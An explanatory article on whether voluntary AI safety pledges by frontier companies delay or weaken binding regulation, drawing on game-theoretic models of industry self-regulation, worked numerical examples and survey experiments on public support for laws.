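# When voluntary safety commitments serve to head off binding regulation of AI

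## Voluntary commitments and how one could replace a law

Since 2023 the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have several times promised governments, in public, to test their systems for dangers, guard them against theft and report what they find. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment, or pledge: a company undertakes to restrain itself beyond what the law requires, and no legal penalty follows if it breaks its word. Under binding regulation a legislature or regulator makes the rule and can fine a company, or stop its product, for breaking it. The European Union's AI Act is an example. Much of AI policy elsewhere has rested on pledges, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

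A voluntary pledge may make a dangerous product safer sooner than any parliament could. The same pledge may also persuade voters and legislators that the industry is already handling the problem, so that a law comes late, is weak or never passes. The debate over what pledges do is much older than AI and has involved chemical makers, securities firms and appliance manufacturers.

User-responsibility messaging means the terms of use, warnings, education campaigns and legal arguments in which companies place the duty to avoid harm on the user. If an accident looks like the user's fault, there seems to be less reason to regulate the product.

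### Between a promise and a law

Some voluntary pledges may be legally enforceable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers, and a broken promise may count as misleading. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary from the week of the first White House pledges, argues that the FTC could enforce some of those pledges on this ground, such as the promises to test for listed risks and to report a system's limitations. The agency had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the privacy principles for moving Europeans' data to the United States. It judges a statement by the impression a reasonable consumer would take from it, so vague wording is only a partial defence.

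This power covers only what a company chose to promise, so it has little effect when the company promises little. The commentary concedes that the companies had chosen soft verbs such as "developing" and "prioritizing".

A code that a regulator can enforce is closer to law. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, industry groups may write their own guidelines and submit them to the FTC, and a company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the Act. Every company must still follow either the approved guidelines or the Act's ordinary rules. No such statute backed the White House and Seoul pledges on AI.

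### Why a company would make one

Restraint costs money, so economists long expected companies to avoid it unless forced. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Thomas Lyon reviewed possible explanations for why some companies cut pollution without being told to.

Voluntary restraint sometimes saves a company money. The chemical company Dow, working with an environmental group, cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. But when the same group then approached 65 other firms, none agreed to a similar project. Lyon concluded that cost savings and environmentally minded customers explained only a modest part of companies' voluntary efforts, and that most of them made sense as a way to influence regulation.

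American chemical makers set up the Responsible Care programme after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey by their trade association had found that Americans trusted the industry about as little as they trusted tobacco companies. The association made the programme a condition of membership, and one of its past presidents called it "the industry's franchise to operate". The association wanted to regain the public's trust and forestall government intervention.

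A company may also want a law that will hurt its competitors more than itself. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but by the 1980s its profit margins on them were thin. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Governments, which had agreed in 1987 to halve production, agreed in June 1990 to end it by 2000. DuPont's promise had shown them that the change was affordable, and DuPont, which led in substitutes, gained most from the phase-out. The aluminium producer Alcoa had a narrower aim when it testified in favour of a mandatory climate law. It wanted the law to give credit for the 22.5 percent cut in emissions it had already made.

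Another motive is to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of an appliance makers' association, who thought the only way to escape regulation was to "move faster than the government". The strength of this motive depends largely on the regulatory threat, meaning how likely companies think it is that a binding rule will pass if they do nothing.

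One pledge can serve several of these purposes, and its signers may have different ones. When six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as sufficient, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signers' motives don't determine a pledge's effect. Legislators who were about to act may feel less need to after a sincere pledge, and they may end up taking the wording of a statute from a cynical one. Motive and effect therefore need separate evidence. Letters, memos and lobbying records can help establish motive, but establishing effect requires some comparison with what would have happened without the pledge.

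### The main AI pledges

Most of these pledges concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges, which the Biden administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, and study harms to society. They also promised to build frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer, which restrains nobody. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
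- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies from several countries, among them Samsung, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The UK government had added further signers by 7 February 2025.
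- February 2025: several companies issued or updated safety frameworks around the AI summit in Paris, the deadline that the Seoul signers had accepted. A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.
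- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding"; Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it.

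Pledges can be compared by breadth, the share of an industry that joins, and depth, how far the pledge goes beyond current law. The White House pledges of 2023 grew broader, from seven companies to sixteen, while the duties stayed much the same. Their depth is hard to judge from the list of topics because some pledges covered only future models. Where they concerned particular models, the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September text only to models more powerful than the signer's own best, so neither covered products already on the market. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, also pointed out that the companies promised to test their models but did not explain how a bad result would affect the decision to release one. The Seoul signers did address that decision, though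 each company sets its own thresholds.

A joint pledge also encourages free riding, in which a company benefits from the better reputation or reduced political pressure that the pledge brings without doing what it requires. According to Wang and colleagues, a company can free ride by staying out of the pledge, signing it and doing nothing, doing only part of the work, or doing the work where no outsider can check it.

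### Building block or blocker

Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that it remained to be seen whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". As written, the pledges were a building block. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies meant them to advance a legal regime and to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day the first companies signed, the administration announced that it would write an executive order and seek bipartisan legislation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, similarly welcomed the Seoul pledge but insisted that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor.

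Voluntary commitments could plausibly lead to a law. When companies try out a practice, legislators learn what it costs, as they did from DuPont. Companies already paying for the practice may want their rivals to pay for it too. Legislators can then make the practice a legal duty, a step called codification. The signers of the 2026 accord allowed for this, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

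A pledge could just as plausibly block a law. Lyon argues that an industry acting together can convince politicians and the public that it has solved the most urgent problems and that their effort would do more good elsewhere. Campaigning is expensive, and a partial success gives people a reason to stop. Officials also gain something to announce without needing a vote. Lyon was fairly relaxed about this, since campaigners who find the pledge inadequate can return with the resources they have saved. His reasoning holds only if they can tell that the pledge is inadequate and get a second political opportunity before serious harm occurs.

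Sometimes the pledge follows a law's defeat. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy. Industry resisted, and the administration gave up by June. Later that year it offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. These programmes came too late to have caused the tax's defeat, but Lyon adds that an industry has more reason to fight a tax if it expects a favourable voluntary programme should the tax fail.

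Academic writers usually call the blocking effect "preemption", as in Maxwell and colleagues' work and *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019). In American law, the word means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, which the White House (2026) proposed for AI in its National Policy Framework. Both can appear in the same news story, because a company might offer the federal government a pledge while asking it to override California's laws. The clearer terms are "heading off a law", for making a law less likely, later or weaker than it would have been without the pledge, and "federal preemption", for the override of state law.

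### Two tests and four outcomes

Whether a pledge did good and whether it displaced a law are separate questions. A pledge did good if there was less harm than there would have been without it. It displaced a law if the law passed later or in a weaker form than it would have without the pledge, or if the law never passed but otherwise would have.

A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether a pledge changed what companies did or whether it prevented a law. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, the law firm Slaughter and May reported a suspicion that the testing AI companies promised in 2023 was testing they would have done anyway. If so, every company could keep that promise without making anyone safer. Similarly, a legislature that passes no law after a pledge might have passed none without the pledge.

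The harm test is also hard to apply because a law might have passed without the pledge. In an invented example, a product causes 100 serious accidents a year, a pledge would cut that to 80, and a law would cut it to 50. The pledge prevents 20 accidents a year compared with having neither, but leaves 30 more than the law would. If the pledge ends all prospect of a law that would otherwise have passed with probability *p*, the expected number of accidents without the pledge is 100 − 50*p*, which equals 80 when *p* is 0.4. The pledge therefore reduces expected harm when the law had less than a 40 percent chance of passing, and increases it when the chance was higher. Companies have most reason to make a pledge when the threat of regulation is high, which is also when losing the law adds the most expected harm. Studies that compare signers with non-signers usually measure only the pledge's effect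 relative to having neither, which is the 20 accidents prevented in this example.

Putting the two tests together gives four possible outcomes.

| | The law comes as soon and as strong as it would have, or sooner or stronger | The law comes later, weaker or never |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is lower than without the pledge** | The pledge protects people and leaves the law unharmed, or helps it along | The pledge takes the law's place and does better than the law's prospects would have |
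| **Harm is no lower than without the pledge** | The pledge is an empty gesture, but costs the public little | The pledge blocks the law and gives no added protection in return |

No single kind of evidence can place a pledge in this table.

- Economic models work out when a pledge would pay a company and whether the public would gain from it, given assumptions that may not hold.
- Survey experiments show randomly chosen people different pledges, and so isolate the effect on support for a law, which is still some way from a vote in a legislature.
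- Measured results of voluntary programmes can reveal whether members cut harm more than comparable non-members did.
- Industry histories trace what became of a proposed law, or of the blame for an injury, and sometimes include the private documents that establish motive.
- Audits of AI companies check promises against conduct. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average White House signer had promised, but such a score cannot reveal what a company would have done without signing.
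- The legislative record dates the pledges and the bills and preserves what companies asked legislators to do.
- Comparisons between governments offer a rough counterfactual for the law, since some legislated and some relied on pledges, though they differed in much else.
- Company statements to users and courts make plain whom a company holds responsible once somebody has been hurt.

In some of the older cases, a pledge or message served to avoid regulation, and certain warning signs were visible before anyone knew the outcome. Nobody can yet measure the long-run effects of a pledge as recent as the accord of September 2026, so such warning signs are among the few things an observer can check now.

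## Economic models of pledges made under threat of a law

Economists have studied pledges with game theory, which analyzes how each side acts when it anticipates the others' responses. Most of their models concern pollution and measure a firm's restraint as abatement, the amount of pollution it avoids. The same reasoning applies to any costly precaution.

### The smallest pledge that keeps the public at home

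In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, written in 1998 and published in revised form in 2000, events happen in a fixed order:

1. Firms choose how much to abate voluntarily. The amount may be zero.
2. The public sees the amount and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign has a fixed cost, because people must inform themselves, find allies and agree on a strategy, and lobbying costs more on top. If the public campaigns, the firms lobby against it, and the balance of pressure determines how much further abatement the law requires.
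3. The firms produce and sell their goods.

Write *v* for the pledge, *f* for the fixed cost of organising, and *U* for the public's benefit from a given amount of abatement. If the public campaigns after a pledge of *v*, it ends up with total abatement *Z(v)* and spends *m(v)* on lobbying. It therefore stays at home when

*U(v)* ≥ *U(Z(v))* − *m(v)* − *f*.

The smallest pledge that heads off the law leaves the public as well off as it would be if it campaigned for the law. This pledge can be well below what the law would require, because the public gets it for free but would have to pay for a campaign to get the law. The more the campaign would cost, the smaller the pledge. Above some cost, the public would not campaign even if the firms did nothing, so the firms do nothing.

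Suppose, as an invented example, that the public's benefit equals the amount of abatement *x*, that a law would set *x* at 60, and that campaigning for the law would cost the public a total of 25. Abatement costs the firms *x*²/120. The public would gain 60 − 25 = 35 from a law after paying for the campaign, so a pledge of 35 is enough to keep it from campaigning. The pledge costs the firms 35²/120, or about 10, while the law would cost them 60²/120, or 30.

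If the cost of campaigning falls to 5, perhaps because a new database makes polluters easy to identify, the threat of a law becomes stronger. The law is then worth 55 to the public, so the firms must offer a much better pledge, also worth 55. That pledge costs them about 25, which is still less than the law would.

If the firms pledge 35, as before, but secretly keep only half of the pledge, the public gets 17.5. It does not press for a law because it believes it is getting 35.

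| | Abatement | Public's benefit, less campaign costs | Firms' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, when campaigning costs 25 | 60 | 35 | 30 |
| Pledge, when campaigning costs 25 | 35 | 35 | 10.2 |
| The same pledge, half kept | 17.5 | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| Law, when campaigning costs 5 | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| Pledge, when campaigning costs 5 | 55 | 55 | 25.2 |

The half-kept pledge does damage because the public wrongly believes that firms will keep it in full. If people knew that firms keep only half of what they promise, they would campaign unless the pledge reached 70, which would deliver 35. Maxwell and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that the pledge is binding and that the public observes it. Their examples are a factory with a cleaner process built in and a logging company that sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs.

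### Why everyone can gain, and compared with what

In the example the public only breaks even, because the law would set 60 whatever the firms had pledged. Maxwell and colleagues reach the stronger result that both the firms and the public end up better off than if there had been no pledge and the public had fought for a law. They argue that this is because a pledge also improves the position from which the public would fight. A law adds less on top of a pledge than it would have required without one, but the total is still higher.

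A small change to the example shows this. Suppose a campaign would leave total abatement at 60 plus a fifth of what the firms had pledged. If campaigning costs the public 25, it refrains only if *v* ≥ 60 + *v*/5 − 25, which means a pledge of at least 43.75. The public gets 43.75 instead of 35, and the firms pay 16 instead of 30. The result requires that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Maxwell and colleagues say there is no general reason to expect this interaction to be positive or negative, and they assume it is small.

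The pledge produces a larger total gain than the law only because it avoids the campaign needed to pass the law. In the original example, the law yields 60, less 30 for the firms and 25 for the campaign, which leaves a total gain of 5. The pledge of 35 yields a total of about 25. If the government imposed 60 without a campaign, the total would be 30. Even the half-kept pledge yields about 15, which still beats the law's 5, although the public loses half of what it was due. A rise in total welfare is therefore no reassurance to a reader who cares mainly about harm to the public.

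Maxwell and colleagues find that the law in this model is weaker than the ideal. Each member of the public bears the full cost of lobbying but gets a tiny share of the benefit, so many leave it to others. There are fewer firms, and each has more at stake. In the model, a pledge may be closer to the ideal than the law is, or further from it.

One of their two policy conclusions is that governments should be careful about subsidising campaigners. In the modified example, when campaigning costs 15, the firms pledge 56.25 and the public keeps all of it. When campaigning costs only 5, the firms would have to pledge 68.75 to prevent a campaign, which would cost them 39. The law would cost them only 30, so they pledge nothing and accept it. The public then gets 60 from the law minus the 5 spent on campaigning, which leaves 55. Both sides are slightly worse off than when campaigning cost 15. This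 happens only when the threat is already strong. When campaigning is expensive, making it cheaper improves the pledge.

The other conclusion is that competition law should let firms coordinate their pledges. A firm acting alone would prefer that its rivals abate, since their abatement already reduces what a law would add. Separate firms therefore can't sustain as large a pledge as a united industry. They may still manage a small one, because each firm knows that the public will campaign if it drops out. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax on emissions. Some firms free ride in that case too, but a subgroup still has reason to join.

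### The test on toxic emissions

In a 1998 paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested one part of this argument, that the threat of regulation leads to voluntary restraint. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. The researchers tracked seventeen chemicals that no rule limited at the time. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

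Maxwell and colleagues compared states to test whether the threat of regulation contributed to the fall in releases. They measured the threat by the share of a state's population that belonged to either of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, because they reasoned that existing members make a campaign cheaper to organise. Pollution might itself affect membership, so they predicted each state's membership from factors such as education and voting, and used the prediction instead of the actual figure. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, and their releases also fell further over the period. The abstract of the 2000 version of the paper reports the same relationship.

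A federal programme provides a rougher comparison. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited firms to cut releases of these seventeen chemicals, with no penalty for declining. Those releases fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme signalled which chemicals the agency might regulate next. It also offered favourable publicity and some technical help, which could also have led firms to cut releases.

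The evidence supports the idea that firms restrain themselves more where organised opposition is stronger. It doesn't establish that they were responding to the prospect of a law in particular, since a state with many environmentalists also has more customers, neighbours and employees who object to pollution. There were no figures from before 1987 against which to measure the effect of publishing the data. And the test has no bearing on whether the cuts headed off any law, or whether the public gained if they did. Those remain predictions of the theory. (Modest pledges did reduce demand for strict rules in the survey experiments of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*)

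### Bargaining with a regulator

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms announce a pledge and the public reacts, with no negotiation. Many real pledges come out of talks with a government, which Segerson and Miceli modelled in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In their model, if the talks fail, a law follows with some fixed probability.

If costs are the same, there is no campaigning, and the law has a one in four chance of passing, firms will still accept some abatement to avoid it. The law would cost them 30, so their expected cost without a deal is a quarter of that, or 7.5. They will therefore agree to abate up to 30, which also costs 7.5. The law would require abatement of 60, so a regulator who wants as much abatement as possible expects 15 without a deal. Any agreement between 15 and 30 suits both sides, and the outcome depends on who bargains better. Even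 the strictest of these agreements requires only half as much abatement as the law would, because the law is unlikely to pass.

In Fleckinger and Glachant's (2010) model, *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, a firm can weaken the threat of a law by restraining itself before talks begin. The regulator chooses how hard to push for a law if the talks fail, and it pushes less hard when the firm has already acted because a law would then achieve less.

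Suppose that obtaining a probability *p* of a law costs the regulator 20*p*² in effort, and that the regulator counts the firm's costs as well as the public's benefit. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator pushes until the chance of a law is 75 percent. If the firm has already abated 20, the regulator stops at 33 percent. What follows depends on whether a negotiated agreement is possible:

- If the regulator can only legislate, the firm's early move raises total welfare from about 11 to 19. It saves effort and captures the cheapest reductions with certainty. Expected abatement nevertheless falls, from 45 to 33.
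- If the regulator can negotiate, the early move weakens the regulator's hand. The most the firm will agree to drops from 52 to 38. A regulator able to push the firm to its limit would have done better had the firm done nothing in advance.

Fleckinger and Glachant find that early self-restraint generally raises welfare when legislation is the only tool and lowers it when a negotiated agreement follows. The finding is fragile, because early restraint makes no difference to welfare if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is instead of how likely it is to pass. They also report that Lyon and Maxwell reached the opposite result in a 2003 model in which the government tries for a tax first and offers a subsidised agreement only if the tax fails. The order of events matters a good deal, and it can be established from the history of an actual pledge.

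### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, examined what difference this makes. In this model, the regulator can respond to a broken agreement only by going to the legislature, which is open to influence. The key legislator gives weight *w* to public welfare and 1 − *w* to campaign contributions from the polluter.

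With the cost curve from the earlier example, the ideal level of abatement is 60 and the legislature enacts 60*w*. If *w* is one half, the law requires 30, which costs the firm 7.5 on top of the 7.5 it spent on contributions to get the requirement that low. The legislative route costs the firm 15 in total, so it would accept an agreement of up to about 42 to avoid it. An agreement stricter than the law would therefore be possible if it could be perfectly enforced. Glachant proves that under this condition both sides can always find an agreement that improves on the lobbied law, though it never reaches the ideal.

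Without enforcement, the firm compares the cost of keeping its pledge now with the cost of 15 it would face later. Let δ be the weight it gives to that later cost.

A patient firm with δ = 0.9 keeps any agreement up to 40, which is stricter than the law's 30. An impatient firm with δ = 0.4 keeps agreements only up to about 27, so any agreement it would honour is weaker than the law. It will still sign a stricter one. If it signs for 40 and doesn't comply, the law arrives later and costs it 6 in today's terms instead of 15. Glachant calls this a delaying strategy. In the model, a firm is willing to sign any agreement because it can always gain from the delay, so a company's willingness to sign is no evidence that it intends to comply.

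For this cost curve, an agreement that the firm will keep can improve on the law only if δ is greater than *w*. Heavy lobbying of the legislature makes this condition easier to meet, but only because it weakens the law. If *w* is 0.1 and δ is 0.4, the law would require 6 and the firm would keep an agreement of 12, against an ideal of 60. The agreement is also low because the punishment for breaking it is the same weak law.

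### Boycotts, and pledges that invite regulation

Campaigners sometimes put pressure on a firm directly, for example by organising a boycott, instead of going to the government. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled this as a contest of endurance between a firm and activists, with and without a regulator who might step in.

Where no regulator is active, a firm regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott. The option of self-regulation hurts the firm and helps the activists, who have no other way to get what they want. Where a regulator is active, the firm regulates itself to head off public regulation, and the option helps the firm and hurts the activists. Egorov and Harstad (2015) found, in an earlier version of the paper, that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator and public regulation more likely when there is one.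 In both versions, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay, during which harm may continue.

All the models so far assume that firms want to avoid a law. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, considered a firm that wants one. Two firms compete, and the government doesn't know whether a clean technology is cheap or expensive. It would require the technology if it knew it was cheap, but doesn't think that likely enough to act. One firm can adopt the technology at lower cost than its rival. By adopting it voluntarily, that firm shows the government that the technology is cheap. The government then makes it compulsory, which raises the rival's costs more than the firm's own.

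For this to work, the law must be profitable for the cleaner firm even after raising its own costs. The government must also have reason to believe the firm's signal that the technology is cheap. An announcement isn't enough, because the firm would make it whether or not it was true. Adopting the technology before the law requires it is more informative, because early adoption is expensive and costs the firm even more if the technology isn't cheap.

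Early adoption of a technology can mislead the government about its cost. Suppose the government starts out one-third sure that the technology is cheap and needs to be two-thirds sure before it will act. If a firm with cheap technology always adopts it early, the government can rationally respond to early adoption with a law as long as a firm with expensive technology adopts early no more than a quarter of the time. The government will then sometimes impose a law that costs more than it is worth. Denicolò gives DuPont and the oil company Arco as real examples of firms that overcomplied and called for stricter rules.

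A firm with low costs may also prefer not to reveal them. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, notes that a substantial pledge reduces the risk of regulation but makes the firm a target for strict enforcement if a law passes anyway. A firm that does as little as the rest of the industry preserves its chance of lenient treatment. A modest pledge therefore doesn't prove that a larger one would have been expensive.

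These models make the historical record harder to interpret. Stricter rules often follow voluntary action, as Denicolò's model predicts. But Denicolò concedes that the same sequence would appear if firms had tried to head off a law and failed, or had only weakened it. The cases differ in whether the firms asked for the law and whether it hurt their rivals more than themselves.

### Pledges in an AI race

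Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled two AI developers racing for a large prize. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. If it skips them, there is a probability *r* that a disaster wipes out everything it has won.

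When the prize is large, two careful developers each expect half of it. Two careless ones finish faster, and each can expect *s*(1 − *r*) times as much per unit of time, so the pair is better off careful if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, which makes carelessness tempting at much higher levels of risk. Without outside pressure, carefulness prevails only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers face a dilemma in which both would be better off careful but competition makes them careless.

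Punishing every careless developer would fix the dilemma, but it would also suppress risk-taking when the risk is below 33 percent, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They propose letting developers choose whether to commit to safety and punishing only those who commit and then cheat. In simulations where developers copy successful strategies, this produces close to the best outcome at every level of risk. Developers who commit, keep their word and punish cheats become common in much of the dilemma zone. They act carelessly towards rivals who refuse to commit, so those rivals gain no advantage over them by refusing.

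Whether developers keep the agreement depends on the punishment, which slows the cheat down and, if another developer imposes it, slows that developer too. Few developers cheat when punishing slows the cheat much more than the punisher, but developers who sign and then ignore the agreement can survive when it slows both equally. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution does the punishing.

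A commitment with this kind of penalty is closer to a contract than to the White House and Seoul pledges, which lack one. It isn't obvious how one AI company could slow another down for breaking its word. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the violator's reputation, which works only if outsiders can see the breach. The model also doesn't include a legislature, so it can't show whether a commitment would delay a law.

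A more serious problem is that, in the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but harms nobody else. This is why skipping precautions can come out as the better choice for society at a 30 percent risk of disaster. If an AI accident would injure people outside the race, as most arguments for regulating AI assume, the range of cases in which carelessness benefits society shrinks and may vanish.

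Other assumptions in these models also fit AI badly. Maxwell and colleagues assume that the public can observe what firms do. Outsiders can, at least in principle, measure a factory's emissions at its fence, but AI companies do much of their promised testing in private, and auditors could confirm only part of what the White House signers had promised. AI pledges may be closer to the half-kept pledge in the worked example than to the fully kept one.

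The public also has to know how much harm a precaution prevents. If each unit of abatement is really worth twice what people think, the earlier pledge of 35 gives them 70, but a law would have netted them 120 − 25 = 95. They have lost 25 without any company breaking its word. If each unit is worth only half of what they think, the pledge leaves them better off, because it gives them 17.5 and the law would have netted them 5. For AI, the size of the harm is in dispute. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of a technology may become clear only after people have adopted it widely, when it may be too late to regulate it well.

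In Glachant's model, a company keeps an unenforceable promise only if it is patient enough to care about a law that would arrive later. A company that expects the AI market to be settled among a few rivals within two years has little reason to fear a law that would take five, and could profitably sign a demanding pledge it did not intend to keep.

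## Survey experiments on pledges and support for laws

In the economic models, people want a law less once they see an industry restraining itself. Survey experiments can test this assumption because researchers randomly assign who reads about which pledge.

### Industry pledges and strict laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran the main experiments of this kind for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using six environmental issues. Participants rated their support for a strict law from 0 to 100, read about a hypothetical voluntary programme in the relevant industry, and then rated the law again. The researchers randomly varied the programme's breadth and depth.

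The participants came from groups that push for laws or help make them. They included 2,374 affiliates of Audubon, an American bird-conservation society; 1,722 people who had signed petitions; 1,708 members of the public; and two samples of government officials, one of 923 and one of 608.

Average support among the Audubon affiliates started at 69. A broad, deep programme lowered it by 20 points, and a broad, shallow one by 14. Narrow programmes, which only some companies had joined, lowered it by 2 to 3 points.

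Breadth mattered more than depth. Support for the law fell by 11 or 12 more points when the whole industry had joined a shallow programme than when only part of it had. Making an industry-wide programme deep instead of shallow lowered support by another 6 points, while deepening a narrow programme changed almost nothing. Voters and officials reacted in the same direction. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part.

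One plausible reason is that a law binds the companies that would never volunteer. Once every company has joined a programme, that advantage seems to disappear, even if the programme requires little. An industry may therefore do more to head off a law by signing up the last few companies to a mild pledge than through large efforts by its leaders, even though the leaders' efforts can reduce harm more. In a hypothetical industry of ten equal polluters, total pollution falls by 5 percent if all ten cut theirs by 5 percent, and by 15 percent if only three cut theirs by half. The experiments suggest that the public would still want a law in the second case.

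People can judge an AI pledge's breadth from its list of signers, but they need some knowledge of how companies test models to judge its depth. Because so few companies build frontier AI, a pledge with six or seven signers can seem to cover the industry.

Because people rated the same law twice, some may have guessed that the information in between was meant to change their minds and adjusted their ratings accordingly. That could explain part of the 20-point fall, but it can't easily explain the gap between broad and narrow programmes, since every group rated the law twice. Even the most effective programme moved the average Audubon affiliate only from supporting the strict law to near the middle of the scale, not to opposing it.

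Participants also responded to a description of a programme without seeing whether companies had followed it, so a pledge that companies only partly kept would presumably have influenced them just as much.

### When a company's example raises support

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that announced changes to corporate practice can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. They considered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, which some companies adopt voluntarily and some campaigners want to make compulsory. Corporate action might reassure people that no law is needed, but it might also draw their attention to a problem they hadn't seen as a matter for legislation.

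The difference may lie in what the law would require. Malhotra and colleagues asked about a law much stricter than the voluntary programme, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies had already begun doing. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the change is feasible, much as DuPont did when it gave up CFCs, and opponents then find it harder to call a law extreme. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, one pledge could raise support for a law requiring what was pledged and lower support for anything stronger. An AI pledge to test models might help a bill that requires testing while hurting a bill that requires a licence.

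How much of the industry a programme covers may also explain some of the difference. When only part of an industry changes its practice, the rest still has to be dealt with, and narrow programmes barely lowered support for the strict law even among the Audubon affiliates.

The audiences also differed in what they could learn from a corporate announcement. An affiliate of a conservation society already believes that environmental problems call for action, so the announcement can add little except reassurance. Someone who distrusts campaigners might learn from it that the problem is real. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements to inform the public.

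Public support for a voluntary scheme also depends on its terms. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, surveyed 1,941 Swiss citizens of voting age about reducing environmental damage from pesticides and the finance industry. In one experiment, each participant compared five pairs of proposals that combined voluntary action by companies with some state control. Participants preferred schemes with transparency, monitoring and a trigger for new legislation if voluntary action failed. Such a trigger would answer one objection to pledges, since campaigners would not have to start again from nothing after a failure.

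But a more popular scheme may also be a better substitute for a law, and the Swiss experiments measured support for the schemes, not their effect on demand for ordinary legislation. Kolcava and colleagues also found that participants held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when groups outside the state had helped to design it, an effect that could tempt politicians.

### Small measures and personal effort

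Even a small measure by the government can reduce support for a larger one. In six experiments published in 2019, American behavioural scientists asked people to imagine they were policymakers and decide what to introduce. They offered participants a carbon tax alongside a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

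In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70 percent chose the tax when it was the only policy on offer. When the nudge was also on offer, 55 percent chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. A repeat with 800 people produced smaller drops of about 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

To test whether people simply dislike introducing two policies at once, the researchers paired the tax with an unrelated nudge about pensions. Support for the tax stayed at 44 percent with the pension nudge, whereas the electricity nudge reduced it from 45 to 26 percent. In another experiment, 61 percent backed the tax if they considered it first, against 43 percent if they considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not change support for the nudge. Expertise did little to reduce the effect of order on support for the tax. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than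 half of whom had worked on policy, 76 percent backed it when it came first and 59 percent when it came second.

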